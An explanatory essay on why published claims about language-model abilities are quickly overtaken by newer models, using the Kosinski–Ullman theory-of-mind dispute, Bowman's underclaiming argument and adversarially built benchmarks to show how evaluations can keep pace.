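# Why capability claims about language models are often overtaken by newer models, and how evaluations can keep pace

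## What capability claims are and how they get overtaken

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Developers train these models on very large amounts of writing, and products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. A capability claim is a statement that a language model, or language models in general, can or cannot do some kind of task, such as adding numbers, diagnosing a disease or working out what another person believes. Developers release new models faster than researchers can test the old ones, so many of these claims go out of date soon after they appear, and some are already out of date when they appear.

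In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, described how capability claims get overtaken. Someone claims that a system shows behaviour X. By the time an assessment shows that it does not, a new system has come along, and the claim is now that the new one shows X. Ullman compared testing any one system to the punishment of the Danaids in Greek myth, who must fill a basin with holes in it before they can go free.

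Research on Ullman's own subject soon provided an example. In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's model GPT-3.5 passed story tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. On 16 February Ullman posted a reply showing that small changes to the stories made the model fail, and revised it for the fourth time on 14 March. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month. GPT-3.5 had answered Kosinski's tests correctly 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 95 per cent, according to the news article *Have AI Chatbots Developed Theory of Mind* (2023). Although both researchers had posted their work as preprints, which appear before peer review, a new model still arrived within weeks.

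Reports of what models fail at can also become outdated. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford University study which found that AI often gave people wrong health advice. The participants had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and by the time the study was in the news, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 would not necessarily have done better, because the study traced most of the bad advice to how people asked their questions, and a new release does not by itself change that.

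Researchers took 50 widely cited behaviours of language models, described in papers from late 2022 to late 2025, and ran the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. Overcomplicating simple mathematics problems disappeared in about six weeks, while another behaviour lasted more than three years and three grew stronger. The age of a reported failure is therefore a poor guide to whether newer models still show it.

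### What goes into a test

A model version is one fixed release of a model, with its own date and settings. A product name such as ChatGPT covers many versions, so a reader who knows only the product name often cannot tell which one the researchers tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) audited 40 publications, hand-picked for variety, and found that only seven identified the tested version precisely. Even a version's name may not identify the model that answered. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has said that some requests to Claude Fable 5 could go to a different model, Opus 4.8, when they set off a safeguard.

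Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, separate a model from the conditions under which it is tested. They identify the model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They count everything else as test conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the rule for choosing among likely next words and any hidden instructions that a company adds. They admit that this line is largely a convention, but it is useful here because it lets us describe the same model as doing well under one set of conditions and badly under another.

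Most capability claims rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K as an example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, using grade-school word problems. A model's score is the share of its answers that exactly match the stored ones.

Inferring an ability from a score can fail. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on it does not predict success with awkward numbers. Their review of 445 benchmarks found that 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity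 in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers nonetheless often report scores as if they were capabilities.

One way to check the inference is to use variants, which are changed versions of a test item that anyone with the ability under test should still answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. Harding and Sharadin distinguish changes that keep the problem the same, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34", from changes that should produce a different answer, such as replacing 23 with 24. If the model had been following an instruction to answer 57 to every question, it would still have been right about 23 + 34, but replacing 23 with 24 would have revealed that its correct answer was a coincidence.

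Some definitions build this requirement in. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) says that a capability is present in a model *M* when

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \geq \tau$$

and when the result also survives small changes of wording. Here *q* is a question drawn from a range of questions *Q*, *p* is a prompt drawn from a range of prompts *P*, *m* is the score, and τ is a baseline that the average score has to stay clearly above. One lucky answer cannot satisfy this definition, and neither can one lucky phrasing.

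The same paper separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out, from absent ones, which would take further training. Telling them apart depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and computing time that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. Placing a few solved examples before the question or asking for intermediate steps often raises scores without changing the model's parameters. Even very small details of a prompt can matter. Ullman had to correct one result after finding that a stray double space had changed GPT-3.5's most probable answer.

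Small losses from weak elicitation can also add up. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) give a hypothetical example in which nine separate choices about the model and its settings each preserve 90 per cent of what the best choice would give. If the losses multiply, about 39 per cent (0.9⁹) is left. They warn that real settings interact and can make up for one another, so the figure illustrates how losses could compound and is not an estimate for any actual study.

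Elicitation has become more important with reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computing power for each question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this technique with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Users can turn the reasoning on or off in many of these models, so one model name may refer to two very different levels of performance. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 21.2 per cent of the full papers they examined on reasoning models disclosed which setting the researchers had used, compared with 2.2 per cent of abstracts.

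### Four kinds of claim

"GPT-3.5 passed", "GPT-3.5 can", "language models can" and "language models never could" are different statements, and a newer model bears on them differently.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could overturn it | Can a newer model overturn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | GPT-3.5 answered 90 per cent of these stories correctly | A mistake in the test or the scoring | No |
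| Ability of one version | GPT-3.5 has, or lacks, theory of mind | Variants or better elicitation, tried on GPT-3.5 itself | No |
| Ability of language models | Language models have, or lack, theory of mind | Tests of other versions | Often, above all when the claim is that they lack it |
| Impossibility | Language models cannot have theory of mind | A single model that has it | Yes |

A result is a piece of history. If researchers ran the test and scored it properly, no later release changes what happened.

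Whether the tested version has the ability is a harder question, but it still concerns only that version. Harding and Sharadin argue that a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. They check that explanation with changes like those to 23 + 34. A model may therefore pass a test without having the ability, because it memorised the answers, or fail despite having it, because the tester did not find the right conditions. In either case, Ullman's finding about GPT-3.5 has to be judged on evidence from GPT-3.5, not GPT-4.

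A capability claim becomes easier to overtake when it leaves out the model version. Iacono contrasts a dated observation, that GPT-4o scored 68 per cent when queried in September 2024, with the statement that large language models achieve 68 per cent. The second statement covers a group of models that changes every few weeks. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts in their audit state conclusions about "AI" as a category. They describe a hypothetical study of GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, tested with no reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". One stronger model could make the headline false even though the experiment was sound.

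General claims are also ambiguous, because "language models can do X" may mean that at least one of them can or that current ones usually can. If one model has the ability, the first claim stays true whatever is released later. What current models usually do can improve or decline, although an apparent decline needs checking. GPT-4 once seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates, but Harding and Sharadin report that the cause was a superficial change in how the model formatted its code, which the scoring rule could not handle.

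An impossibility claim needs an argument about how language models work. Failed tests cannot establish it, however many there are, because the next model might pass. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) discuss one such claim, that these models can master the forms of language but not the thinking that people do with it. Ullman made no such claim. Ullman wrote that machines could in principle reproduce any human mental ability, and that later models may well pass the altered-story tests. Citing Ullman's paper as proof that language models cannot have theory of mind turns a finding about GPT-3.5 into an impossibility claim.

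### Counting the successors

A general claim about language models can be several models out of date by the time it is published. Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 January 2026 and a new one every three months after that. Researchers run their first test on 15 January and publish nine months later, on 15 October. By then the developer has released three newer models, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. A team that starts on 15 March instead publishes on 15 December, also three models behind. If the model is *a* months old at the first test, the study takes *T* months and releases come every *r* months, the number of successors at publication is (*a* + *T*)/*r*, rounded down. Someone who cites the January study a year after publication is citing results for a model with seven successors.

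These figures are plausible. Across the publications in Iacono's collection, the newest model tested was a median of about nine months old at publication. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and, according to Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, Claude Fable 5.1 in September. A study that compares several developers has more releases to keep up with. Iacono lists seven models from six companies that were released or announced between 24 April and 16 July 2026.

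Faster publication reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a study takes one month and a successor model comes out on 1 April, a team that starts on 15 January publishes before the release, but a team that starts on 15 March is overtaken before it can publish.

Researchers have drawn three lessons from this. Ullman recommends meeting each new success with a strong presumption that the model lacks the ability, and letting a revealing failure outweigh a high average score. Van Dijk and colleagues, by contrast, warn against "underclaiming", or playing down what language models do and learn, and point out that a model may fail a test because the test is poorly suited to eliciting the ability. A third response is to rely less on results from any single model and measure the whole series. Gringras and Salahshoor find this approach in the work of the UK AI Security Institute, a government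 body that tests advanced models and treats each benchmark result as a snapshot of a moving target. Their own audit uses a similar measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks to place models of different dates on one scale.

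## The case for doubting each new success

Ullman's advice to start by presuming that a model lacks the ability came out of a dispute with Kosinski over two very short stories. The stories were false-belief tasks, which psychologists use to test whether a child can track what someone else wrongly believes.

### Kosinski's two stories

In the unexpected contents task, a container holds something other than what its label says. *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) describes a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. Anyone tracking Sam's beliefs will say that she expects chocolate, while knowing that the bag holds popcorn.

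In the unexpected transfer task, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and then leaves too. When John comes back, he should look in the basket.

Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 each story followed by the start of a sentence, and recorded the probability the model gave each possible next word. After "She believes that the bag is full of", "chocolate" had a probability of 99 per cent. The word "believes" might hint that something is wrong, so a second sentence said instead that Sam was delighted to find the bag because she loves eating a certain food, which the model had to name. "Chocolate" got 82 per cent there and "popcorn" 14. A third sentence tested for the bag's actual contents, and the model gave "popcorn" 100 per cent. In the other story, the model gave the cat's actual location as the box, and gave "basket" 98 per cent both for where John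 thinks the cat is and for where he will look.

GPT-3.5's training data might have included the classic versions of these tasks, so research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 20 new stories of each type. Kosinski also made a reversed version of each story, with the two objects or places swapped, and counted a task as solved only if the model completed all six sentences correctly. GPT-3.5 solved 17 of the contents tasks and all 20 transfer tasks, about the level of nine-year-old children. (In later revisions, Kosinski put the score on the original tasks at 90 per cent.) A version of GPT-3 from January 2022 had solved 70 per cent, and the first version of the largest GPT-3 model about 30 per cent.

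Two further checks made it less likely that GPT-3.5 was relying on a simple trick. When Kosinski shuffled the words of the two stories 10,000 times, the model gave the right combination of answers in 3 per cent of cases for the popcorn story and 11 per cent for the cat story, below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. The model was therefore not getting its answers from word counts alone. Kosinski also added a scene in which Mark moves the cat while John watches. The probability the model gave to John looking in the basket fell from 80 per cent to 10, so it was not just naming the last place where John had put the cat.

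Kosinski offered two explanations. Something like theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. Or GPT-3.5 might be using some unknown pattern in language to solve these tasks without theory of mind. Psychologists would then have to re-examine decades of research, because people could be using the same pattern. Ullman restates this as a dilemma in which one must either accept the tests and grant that models have theory of mind, or deny that they have it and perhaps scrap the tests.

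### Eight changes to the stories

Ullman first disputed that GPT-3.5 really passed. He changed the popcorn story and the cat story in four ways each, so that the character no longer had a reason to hold the false belief. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer, which is "chocolate" in the first four rows and the cat's original place in the others. The direct sentence is about what the character believes or thinks, and the indirect one is about what Sam loves eating or where the character will look.

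| Change to the story | Wrong answer, direct sentence | Wrong answer, indirect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% | 74% |
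| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The sentence is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer the highest probability in 15 of the 16 cases. It kept answering with the label, or the cat's first location, regardless of what the character could see or had heard. With the transparent containers, it made this mistake even when John looked carefully around the room. It also failed when the box was opaque but the cat's tail was sticking out of it.

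Some of the eight stories are better tests than others. If Sam can neither read nor see into the bag, Sam has no reason to expect popcorn, so "chocolate" and "popcorn" are both wrong answers. The story about Mark is the cleanest test because it requires no knowledge of glass or telephone calls. Mark moved the cat, so he knows where he put it. Even there, the model gave almost all the probability to the wrong answer about what Mark thinks, but split it nearly evenly on where he will look.

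GPT-3.5's one correct answer concerned the transparent bag. When the sentence was about what Sam loves eating, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58 per cent. Ullman had to correct this result because the prompt had contained a stray double space just before "Sam finds the bag". With the extra space, "chocolate" was the more likely answer, at 53 per cent.

An extra space has no bearing on Sam's beliefs, so the correction supports Ullman's view that irrelevant details were swaying the model. It also makes any single wording a weak basis for concluding that a model has failed or succeeded. Answers at 95 per cent or more are probably harder to reverse than one at 53 per cent. But Ullman mostly reported one wording of each change, and mentioned trying other cases without listing them all, so a reader cannot work out how often GPT-3.5 failed.

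### One failure against many successes

Ullman anticipated the objection that eight failures are outliers. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, then fails on 213 × 261. It scores above 99 per cent, but nobody should conclude that it has learned to multiply. It could have memorised the small products, whereas a general method would also work on larger numbers.

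Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call this kind of argument the robustness strategy in *Deflating Deflationism*. According to this argument, a model that has a capability should do well on every task for which that capability is enough. If the model fails one of those tasks, the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, so we should be less confident that the model has it.

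How much a failure shows about a capability depends largely on whether that capability is enough for the task. A person who knows how to multiply may still get 213 × 261 wrong without pen and paper, because the calculation also takes a good memory. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of language models that miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry". Models receive text in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to the letters, so the mistake is weak evidence of whether they can count. People also make predictable mistakes. For example, many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

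One failure can therefore outweigh many successes, but only after the tester has ruled out other reasons for it. Ullman had not done so in every case. Failure on the story with the cat on the containers, Ullman wrote, might have come from a weakness in theory of mind, in picturing the scene or in understanding words like "on" and "in".

### Kosinski's reply

Kosinski replied in a revised version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight true-belief stories, in which the character's belief is correct. Seven of the eight fit that description; the exception is the one in which Sam cannot read. According to Kosinski, a few failures do not show how often a model fails, and no number of failures can prove that an ability is absent, just as seeing many white swans cannot prove that there are no black ones.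 A failure may also have an unrelated cause. Underprivileged children once got an intelligence-test question wrong because they did not know the word "regatta", and GPT-3.5 might have failed because it did not understand transparency.

The complaint about two tasks out of 40 is fair. The swan argument is a good answer to a claim that something is impossible, but Ullman had not made such a claim.

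After comments from reviewers, Kosinski reworked the stories and added three true-belief controls to each. In the popcorn controls, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag holds. In the cat controls, John watches the move, Mark tells him about it, or Mark puts the cat back where it was. With the reversed versions, each task now had eight stories and 16 sentences to complete, and the model had to get all 16 right.

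Suppose a model correctly completed every sentence about what was in the bag but always repeated the label when completing a sentence about Sam's belief. It would get all eight answers about the contents right, plus four about Sam's belief: those for the original story, the story with the correct label and the reversed versions of both. That is 12 out of 16, or 75 per cent, but the model would not solve a single task, because Kosinski's scoring requires all 16 answers to be right, much as Ullman had recommended. However, this rule also heavily penalises occasional random errors. A model that got each answer right 98 per cent of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would solve only about 72 per cent of the tasks (0.98¹⁶).

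The version of GPT-3.5 that had solved 90 per cent of the original tasks solved 60 per cent of the reworked ones, and 20 per cent once Kosinski added the controls. The last score is below the average for three-year-olds. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell much less, from 95 per cent to 75, about the level of six-year-olds. It solved 90 per cent of the contents tasks and 60 per cent of the transfer tasks. The journal version of the paper, published in October 2024, gives the same overall scores.

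Kosinski's own controls therefore confirmed Ullman's doubts about GPT-3.5, on 40 tasks instead of two. By then Kosinski was basing his case on GPT-4, which fits Ullman's comparison with the Danaids. GPT-4's 75 per cent is much stronger evidence than GPT-3.5's original score, because a model that relies on one simple habit cannot solve tasks scored in this way. But the controls did not include a transparent bag, a character who cannot read or a character who wrote the misleading label herself, so we cannot infer from the score how GPT-4 would have done on those.

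### What the transparent bag measures

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), investigated why models fail on the transparent-container story. Their method, SCALPEL, takes a story that a model fails on and changes it one small step at a time, with each step stating something the reader would otherwise have to infer. If the score rises after a step, the model was probably missing that inference.

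In each of 14 stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to choose between two foods, one named on a container's label and the other actually inside. Each model answered every version of every story 20 times. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
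| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 19% | 20% |
| The character reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| The character looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| The character looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| The character looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| The character looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

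Explaining the word "transparent" did not help either model, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion that the models did not understand transparency. Saying that the character looked at the container helped somewhat. Saying that she recognised the contents produced a large improvement, but only for GPT-4.

The last two rows show checks for other explanations. The extra sentence put more words between the label and the answer, and it mentioned the character's mental state. Each of these helped a little by itself, but neither brought the score close to 90 per cent. Pi and colleagues ran these two checks only on GPT-4 because OpenAI had deprecated the version of GPT-3.5 they had been using.

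To answer a variant like this one correctly, a model has to infer that a person reading the label will look at the container, that they will recognise the contents through its transparent walls, and that once they have recognised popcorn they will not believe the label. A wrong answer doesn't show which inference failed. Pi and colleagues place GPT-4's main weakness at the second, the step from looking to recognising. They conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching the stories to familiar ones, because the versions it passed were no closer to Kosinski's originals than the ones it failed. But they also consider the missing step arguably part of theory of mind, so they do not credit GPT-4 with a robust form of it.

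The 90 per cent needs careful reading for the same reason. The transparent bag was meant largely to test whether a model can work out what Sam knows from what she can see, and the sentence about recognising gives the model that answer. The model still has to keep a misleading label from overriding information already in the story. GPT-4 could do that and GPT-3.5 mostly could not, which is a real difference, but a smaller one than a jump from 20 to 90 per cent suggests.

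It is also unclear how well people do on the transparent-container variant. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a range of theory of mind tests, and Pi and colleagues cite it as finding that people were also relatively unsuccessful with this change. If many adults get the variant wrong, a model's failure on it is weaker evidence that the model lacks theory of mind. Ullman reported no results from people on the eight stories. He later co-wrote *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), which Pi and colleagues cite for the argument that altered stories can add other demands and so hide an ability the model has.

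### More models and more tests

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) addressed the complaint that Ullman had altered only two tasks. They applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's whole collection wherever the changes fitted, with one author writing each new story and another checking it. They also added true-belief stories of their own, which brought the set to 183 examples. The title of their paper, *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended hints.

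The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 97.5 per cent on the original transfer stories, 83.3 per cent when someone told the character about the move, and 68.8 per cent when the question was about the other person. It got nothing right when the containers were transparent or when the object was on them instead of in them. The January 2022 version of GPT-3 had scored 66.7 and 71.4 per cent on those last two changes. The newer model was better on the familiar stories but worse on some of the altered ones. These percentages rest on only 73 examples, covering the original transfer stories and all four changes, though repeated runs gave much the same answers.

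In one of their examples, Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while both of them are in the room. ChatGPT wrongly answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not seen Michal move the ring, though nothing in the story supports this. The answer fits the usual version of the story, in which Natalie leaves the room.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for errors like this. People seldom write stories in which someone sees an object move and then looks for it in the right place, so a model trained on human writing may favour the surprising ending. Training chatbots to be helpful may also lead them to treat every detail as important, including a label that the character cannot read. If the second explanation is right, the model misjudges why the detail is there, which is a different fault from being unable to follow what someone believes.

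They also ran 15 models on six sets of tests covering social situations, false beliefs, reasoning about who knows what, and *faux pas*, or tactless remarks. The best model scored 96 per cent on one set of questions about social behaviour. On the *faux pas* stories, GPT-4 answered 74 per cent of the individual questions correctly but got every question right in only 27 per cent of the stories, slightly less than a program that always gave the most common answer. Strachan and colleagues also found that GPT-4 models struggled with *faux pas*, but traced this to excessive caution about committing to a conclusion rather than a failure to draw the inference.

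Shapira and colleagues conclude from results like these that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. They add that a model should succeed however the tester puts the question. If "in general" means without any gaps, their rule is true by definition, but hardly any person would meet that standard. People also miss tactless remarks and apparently make mistakes on tasks with transparent containers. The tests better support a more modest conclusion, which Shapira and colleagues also state, that models in 2023 had some of these abilities but small changes to the tasks could make them fail.

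### Where to start from

Ullman starts from scepticism mainly because people are too quick to see minds in things. We see faces in clouds and talk about what the wind wants, so we are likely to overestimate a machine that writes fluent sentences. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding.

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) base their published reply to Kosinski, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, on Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal research that behaviour should be explained by a simpler mental process where one will do. They concede that the rule may lack a justification, but they want researchers to exclude simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before crediting a model with theory of mind. They propose the transparent container as a check. They think a model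 that still attributes a false belief to the character in that test has probably been explicitly trained on stories of the usual pattern.

Grzankowski and colleagues start from the opposite presumption, that we should accept the appearance of a mind until we have a reason not to. They draw on Alan Turing, who held that we should judge machines by the standards we apply to people and animals. If long conversation with an unseen pen-pal would convince us that the pen-pal had a mind, it would be arbitrary to change our view on learning that it was a machine. They limit this presumption to states such as beliefs and desires, and are more cautious about conscious experience.

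The tendency to see faces in clouds is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot makes in conversation. It is less of a reason to distrust Kosinski's figures, which came from comparing a model's next word with an answer key. The stronger argument for scepticism is that a model can pass many tests without the ability, and a small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has theory of mind. A model that has it would pass a certain test 90 per cent of the time, and one that lacks it would pass 30 per cent of the time by some shortcut. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to only 14 per cent:

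$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.3} \approx 0.14$$

Suppose that better controls cut the success rate of the shortcut from 30 per cent to 3. A pass then raises the chance to 61 per cent. Someone who started at 50 per cent would end at 75 with the weak test and 97 with the strong one. In this invented example, the starting point matters most when the test is poor. Ullman would disagree much less with Grzankowski and colleagues about a model that had passed a wide range of well-controlled variants.

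They also raise a question about Ullman's advice to doubt each new model just as strongly. Evidence about one model is relevant to its successor, especially if the developer built them similarly. If several models in a row had passed hard variants, it would be odd to go back to 5 per cent for the next one. Ullman does not say when the presumption should weaken. He thought one could trust the tests for children but deny theory of mind even to a model that passed the altered stories, because we judge minds partly by the process that produces the behaviour. On that view, passing more stories could never be enough to show that a model has theory of mind.

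### Why Ullman published no generator

A generator is a procedure for producing new variants in large numbers. Ullman named some ways to build one, such as changing what the characters can see, adding a message from someone they trust, or asking about every person in the story, but he chose not to supply one. Developers can train a model on huge numbers of examples from a generator or benchmark once it is available. The model might then answer new examples well because it was trained on similar ones, and researchers would be no closer to knowing what it had learned. In a footnote, Ullman apologised to future researchers because publishing even eight variants probably had the same effect on a small scale.

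Kosinski replies to part of this in the revised paper. Some exposure to similar stories is unavoidable, and Kosinski hypothesizes that theory of mind develops through such exposure, as it seems to in children. Learning from examples does not by itself count against an ability. But Ullman points out that a child meets far fewer examples than a language model does. A child who passes is therefore less likely to have seen something close to every question.

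Withholding the generator had drawbacks. Without a large set of variants, Ullman could not say how often GPT-3.5 failed, which was Kosinski's complaint. Other researchers had no standard collection to run on GPT-4 when it came out the following month, so they had to write their own. The protection was also brief, because Shapira and colleagues turned the eight changes into a data set and put it online.

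## The case for doubting reported failures

Ullman's advice protects readers from crediting a model with an ability it lacks. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman (2021) warned of the opposite mistake, which he called underclaiming. He argued that researchers who study language software often make the best current systems look much less capable than they are, in many cases by citing the failures of older ones. The models he discussed are long obsolete, but researchers can make the same mistake wherever models change faster than the papers about them.

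### A failure that outlived its models

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested 16 systems on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions whose answers are always phrases from an accompanying Wikipedia paragraph. It added a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph. One paragraph says that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. The added sentence said that quarterback Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A system that had answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean".

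A program produced the distracting sentences by changing names, numbers and other words in the question and attaching a made-up answer. Online workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer. In the harsher version of the test, Jia and Liang tried up to five sentences on each system and counted the worst result. In the milder version, they added one sentence at random. The average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 75 to 36 under the harsher version.

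| Who answered | Year | Original questions | Harsher version | Milder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, the best system in the 2017 study | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 2020 | 94 | 85 | 89 |
| People | – | 93 | 80 | 89 |

Bowman used the scores up to 2019 to show that newer models had cut the errors roughly in half, and knew of no results for later ones. *Models in the Loop* (2021) supplies the ELECTRA scores. ELECTRA had trained only on ordinary SQuAD questions, without any distracting sentences, and still matched people on the milder version. (The harsher version is a poor guide to human ability, because it gives people up to five chances to slip.)

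Researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it were current. Bowman quotes a 2020 paper by the linguist Tal Linzen that uses it as evidence about "current deep learning systems". But the result came from a different kind of system. Jia and Liang tested neural networks that had learned the task from scratch on SQuAD, whereas BERT and its successors first trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

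The table does not isolate the effect of time, because the models also differ in size. BERT-Large, a bigger version of BERT-Base, scored 74 and 80 on the two altered sets. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) reports that scores on sets like these can also change from one training run to the next, because many of the items are alike and a model tends to get them right or wrong together. That variation could affect the five-point gap between BERT-Base and XLNet-Base, but it could not plausibly explain a rise from 39 to 85.

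### Reading old failures beside new successes

Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing pretrained language models that were presented at the 2021 NAACL computational linguistics conference. Five studied only BERT, which Google had released in 2018, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. A similar check of another conference later in 2021 found a median gap of two years. Ten papers are a small sample, but much larger audits in 2026 also found long delays.

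Researchers can have good reasons to study an old model. Careful analysis takes time, and explaining an earlier finding may require the model that produced it. But when a literature review sets the successes of the newest models beside the failures of older ones, the failures can seem to discredit the successes, even though they come from different models.

Researchers could often have tested a newer model with little extra work. DeBERTa, which came out in 2020, was so similar to BERT in design that most methods for analysing one would work on the other. Yet Bowman reports that BERT did slightly worse than chance on one version of the Winograd Schema Challenge and that DeBERTa scored 96 per cent. The challenge tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" is the piano, but if "wide" becomes "narrow",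 "it" is the door.

"Chance" here means the score for always giving the most common answer. *SuperGLUE* (2019), which introduced this version of the test, reports 65.1 per cent for chance and 64.3 for BERT. The team expected the gap between BERT and people to be hard to close. But they also thought BERT had done badly because it had few examples to learn from, and noted that other systems had just reached 90.4 per cent on a different version after training on extra examples. BERT's low score was therefore partly due to its training, and the jump to 96 per cent overstates how much the models themselves had improved.

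### Tests built from one model's mistakes

Some test sets consist entirely of questions that a particular model got wrong. To build one, researchers pay people to write questions, show them the model's answers as they work, and keep the questions it gets wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) used this method to test whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Bowman argues that a score on such a set does not measure how good a model is in absolute terms.

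Suppose models A, B and C each answer 900 of the same 1,000 questions correctly, and a researcher makes a new test from the 100 that A missed. A scores zero. If B is closely related to A and missed 80 of the same questions, B scores 20 per cent. If C's mistakes are unrelated to A's, C scores about 90 per cent. Model D, which got only 600 of the original questions right, would score about 60 per cent if its mistakes were also unrelated to A's, well ahead of A and B.

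People often disagree about what a sentence implies, so even a careful reader will sometimes differ from the majority answer. A test made only from those cases would give that reader a score of zero, as Bowman points out in the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. Yet one of the papers that Bowman criticises cites *Adversarial NLI*, a test written by people who were trying to defeat a model, as evidence that language models ignore negation. Those people may well have found failures that involved negation, but the test doesn't measure how often models make that mistake in ordinary text.

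In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen, Bowman and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of a related method, which removes from an existing test the items that a chosen model answers easily. On the full version of one benchmark, most of their 18 models scored between 80 and 90 per cent. After the benchmark was filtered with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45 per cent, not far above guessing. Scores fell most for models built on the same base as the filtering model, and the ranking of the others changed with the choice of filter. The filter also kept an unusually large share of items on which human judges had disagreed.

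*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, is a more recent example. Before experts reviewed a question, the organisers tested it on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. About 13,000 questions survived this check. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported initial scores ranging from 2.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 13.4 per cent for o3-mini. They acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn against reading small rises near zero as progress, but they also present the scores as evidence of a large gap between models and human experts. Such a gap may well have existed, but initial scores on a test filtered in this way cannot show how large it was. A later model's score is more informative because nobody chose the questions to defeat it, although a model closely related to those used for filtering would still be at a disadvantage.

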